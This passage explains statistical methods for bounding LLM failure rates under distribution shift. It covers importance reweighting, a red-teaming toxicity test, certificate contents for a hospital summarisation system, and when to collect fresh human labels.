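Zollo and colleagues developed a correction for one kind of change, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of losses for any given input stays the same. In their example, a hospital has notes with reference summaries from another hospital, but its own notes are unlabelled and have a different seasonal mix of illnesses.

The correction starts by estimating how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Suppose 20% of the 500 old messages concern flu, and the share has risen to 50%. Flu messages are then 2.5 times as common as before, and other messages 0.625 times as common. These ratios are called importance weights. Free text has no ready-made categories, so Zollo and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and derive a range for each weight from its predictions.

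Next, they keep each old example with a probability proportional to its weight. In the hospital's case, this keeps all 100 flu messages and a quarter of the 400 others, leaving 200 messages in the new proportions. They compute the usual confidence band from the remaining losses, then loosen it to allow for errors in the weights. The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w, where δ_w is the chance that the weights fall outside their ranges.

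The drawback is a smaller sample. With 200 messages instead of 500, the simplest margin grows from 0.055 to 0.087, before allowing for the weights. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of message that never occurred in the old sample.

The test case was a chatbot facing deliberately harmful questions. The old data were 40,000 questions from the helpful-and-harmless dataset, with toxicity scores for the replies. The new data were 38,961 questions that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming. The aim was to bound the median toxicity under a single prompt, with δ and δ_w both set to 0.05.

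| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from the old data alone | 0.00078 |
| Bound after the correction | 0.01541 |
| Observed on the harmful questions | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound failed by only 0.00005. The corrected bound held, but it is almost 19 times the observed value. Both bounds and the observed value are close to zero on a scale that goes up to 1. A limit on the median allows any level of toxicity in the worse half of the replies, which is where the danger of hostile questions lies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the correction works as intended, but weak evidence that the chatbot was safe under attack.

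The main assumption is reasonable for the toxicity score itself. The model, prompt and classifier stayed the same, so a given question should lead to the same distribution of scores in either dataset. However, hostile questions are likely to draw more of the polite but dangerous replies that the classifier can miss, so the metric gap between the score and actual harm can be larger on the new questions even when the bound on the score is valid.

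The same thing can happen to the hospital. Suppose its judge understates the failure rate by 1 point on ordinary messages and by 10 points on flu messages. The average gap was 2.8 points under the old mix of messages and is 5.5 under the new one. If the hospital reweighted the judge's scores and then added the old gap, it would set its limit 2.7 points too low. It should also reweight the doctors' labels, which would leave only about 160 of the 400.

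Real attackers are harder still to cover. Zollo and colleagues point out that nobody can sample from a truly adversarial distribution in advance, because attacks that are easy to anticipate are not very adversarial. They also see no way to give a useful bound when inputs may change arbitrarily and no data from the new distribution exist. Kotte's failed transfers between datasets show how easily a change in inputs can break a limit.

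### What to write in the certificate

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers outside evaluators official guidance on part of this. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define exactly what they want to measure before they start, treat automated grading as a deliberate design decision, and validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

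The guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until the end of March 2026. In February, NIST also published statistical models of the uncertainty in benchmark results, illustrated with 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The statistical models describe uncertainty in the scores, so evaluators have to check separately whether the scores are right.

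Both sets of advice on automated evaluation concern tests of models in general, and the international guidance doesn't cover red teaming, agents or the interpretation of results. A certificate for a deployed system needs more detail. RAND, a US research organisation that has tested automated graders against experts, describes existing graders as poorly aligned with expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. Developers publish some checks of their graders. OpenAI's GDPval study, for instance, reported how often its grader agreed with professionals when choosing between two outputs, but a hospital can't convert that figure into a true positive rate and a false positive rate for single outputs.

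The evidence so far suggests that the hospital should record at least the following. The numbers are invented but consistent with each other.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target loss | 1 if a doctor who has read the original message finds an error or omission that could affect care; doubtful cases count as 1 |
| System | Model version, prompt, randomness setting and any filter |
| Inputs | First messages from adult patients, in English, received in October |
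| Limit | Average failure rate of at most 8.1%, with approximate 95% confidence, by PPI++ |
| Human labels | 400 summaries chosen at random, of which doctors rejected 28 |
| Judge | Version and grading prompt; flagged 25 of the 28 failures, 4 of the 372 good summaries, and 7.2% of 10,000 others |
| Search | 20 prompts compared on separate data, one tested here |
| Withheld outputs | None |

The raw counts let a reader check the judge's contribution. The 28 rejections alone give an exact limit of about 9.5%, so anyone who distrusts the judge or the approximation can use that figure instead. The counts also show the TPR and FPR, which an agreement rate of 98% would not. If the hospital withheld some summaries, it would have to state whether they count in the average.

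The entry for inputs is important because some guarantees cover very little, and a hospital that quoted one without its scope would mislead its patients. The certificate in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* applies to one fixed batch of comparisons and to the kinds of alteration chosen for the test. The paper states that it does not extend to unseen contexts. The certificate also measures how far scores move from the verdict the same judge would give without the bias, and that verdict may itself be wrong.

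### When to collect new labels

The labels the hospital can keep depend on what has changed. If only the judge changes, the doctors' verdicts are still valid, because they are about the summaries. The hospital can run the new judge on the same 400 summaries and on the large set, and compute a new limit. If the mix of messages changes, it can reweight the old labels, though this reduces the effective sample size. But if the model, the prompt or the randomness setting changes, the old labels describe summaries that the new system might never write, and doctors have to read new summaries. The same applies if the hospital changes its definition of a failure.

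As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* notes, PPI needs labels from a representative part of the target population, so a more accurate judge can't make up for labels from the wrong population. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine the related problem of how well judges fine-tuned for grading work in future use and on new questions.

Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. A March 2026 NIST publication on monitoring describes a growing need to observe AI systems in real-world settings as well as test them before deployment. The hospital can do this most easily by watching the judge's flag rate. A sudden jump would be worth investigating, but a steady rate can hide an increase in failures. Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 7% to 14%, but the new failures are subtler and the judge's TPR falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The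 flag rate would stay at 7.2%.

Only fresh human labels would reveal such a change. If doctors read 100 randomly chosen summaries each month and raised an alarm at 12 or more failures, they would have about a 75% chance of detecting this doubling in the first month. If nothing had changed, they would raise a false alarm in about 5% of months. An alarm would be a reason to suspend the certificate and label a full new sample.
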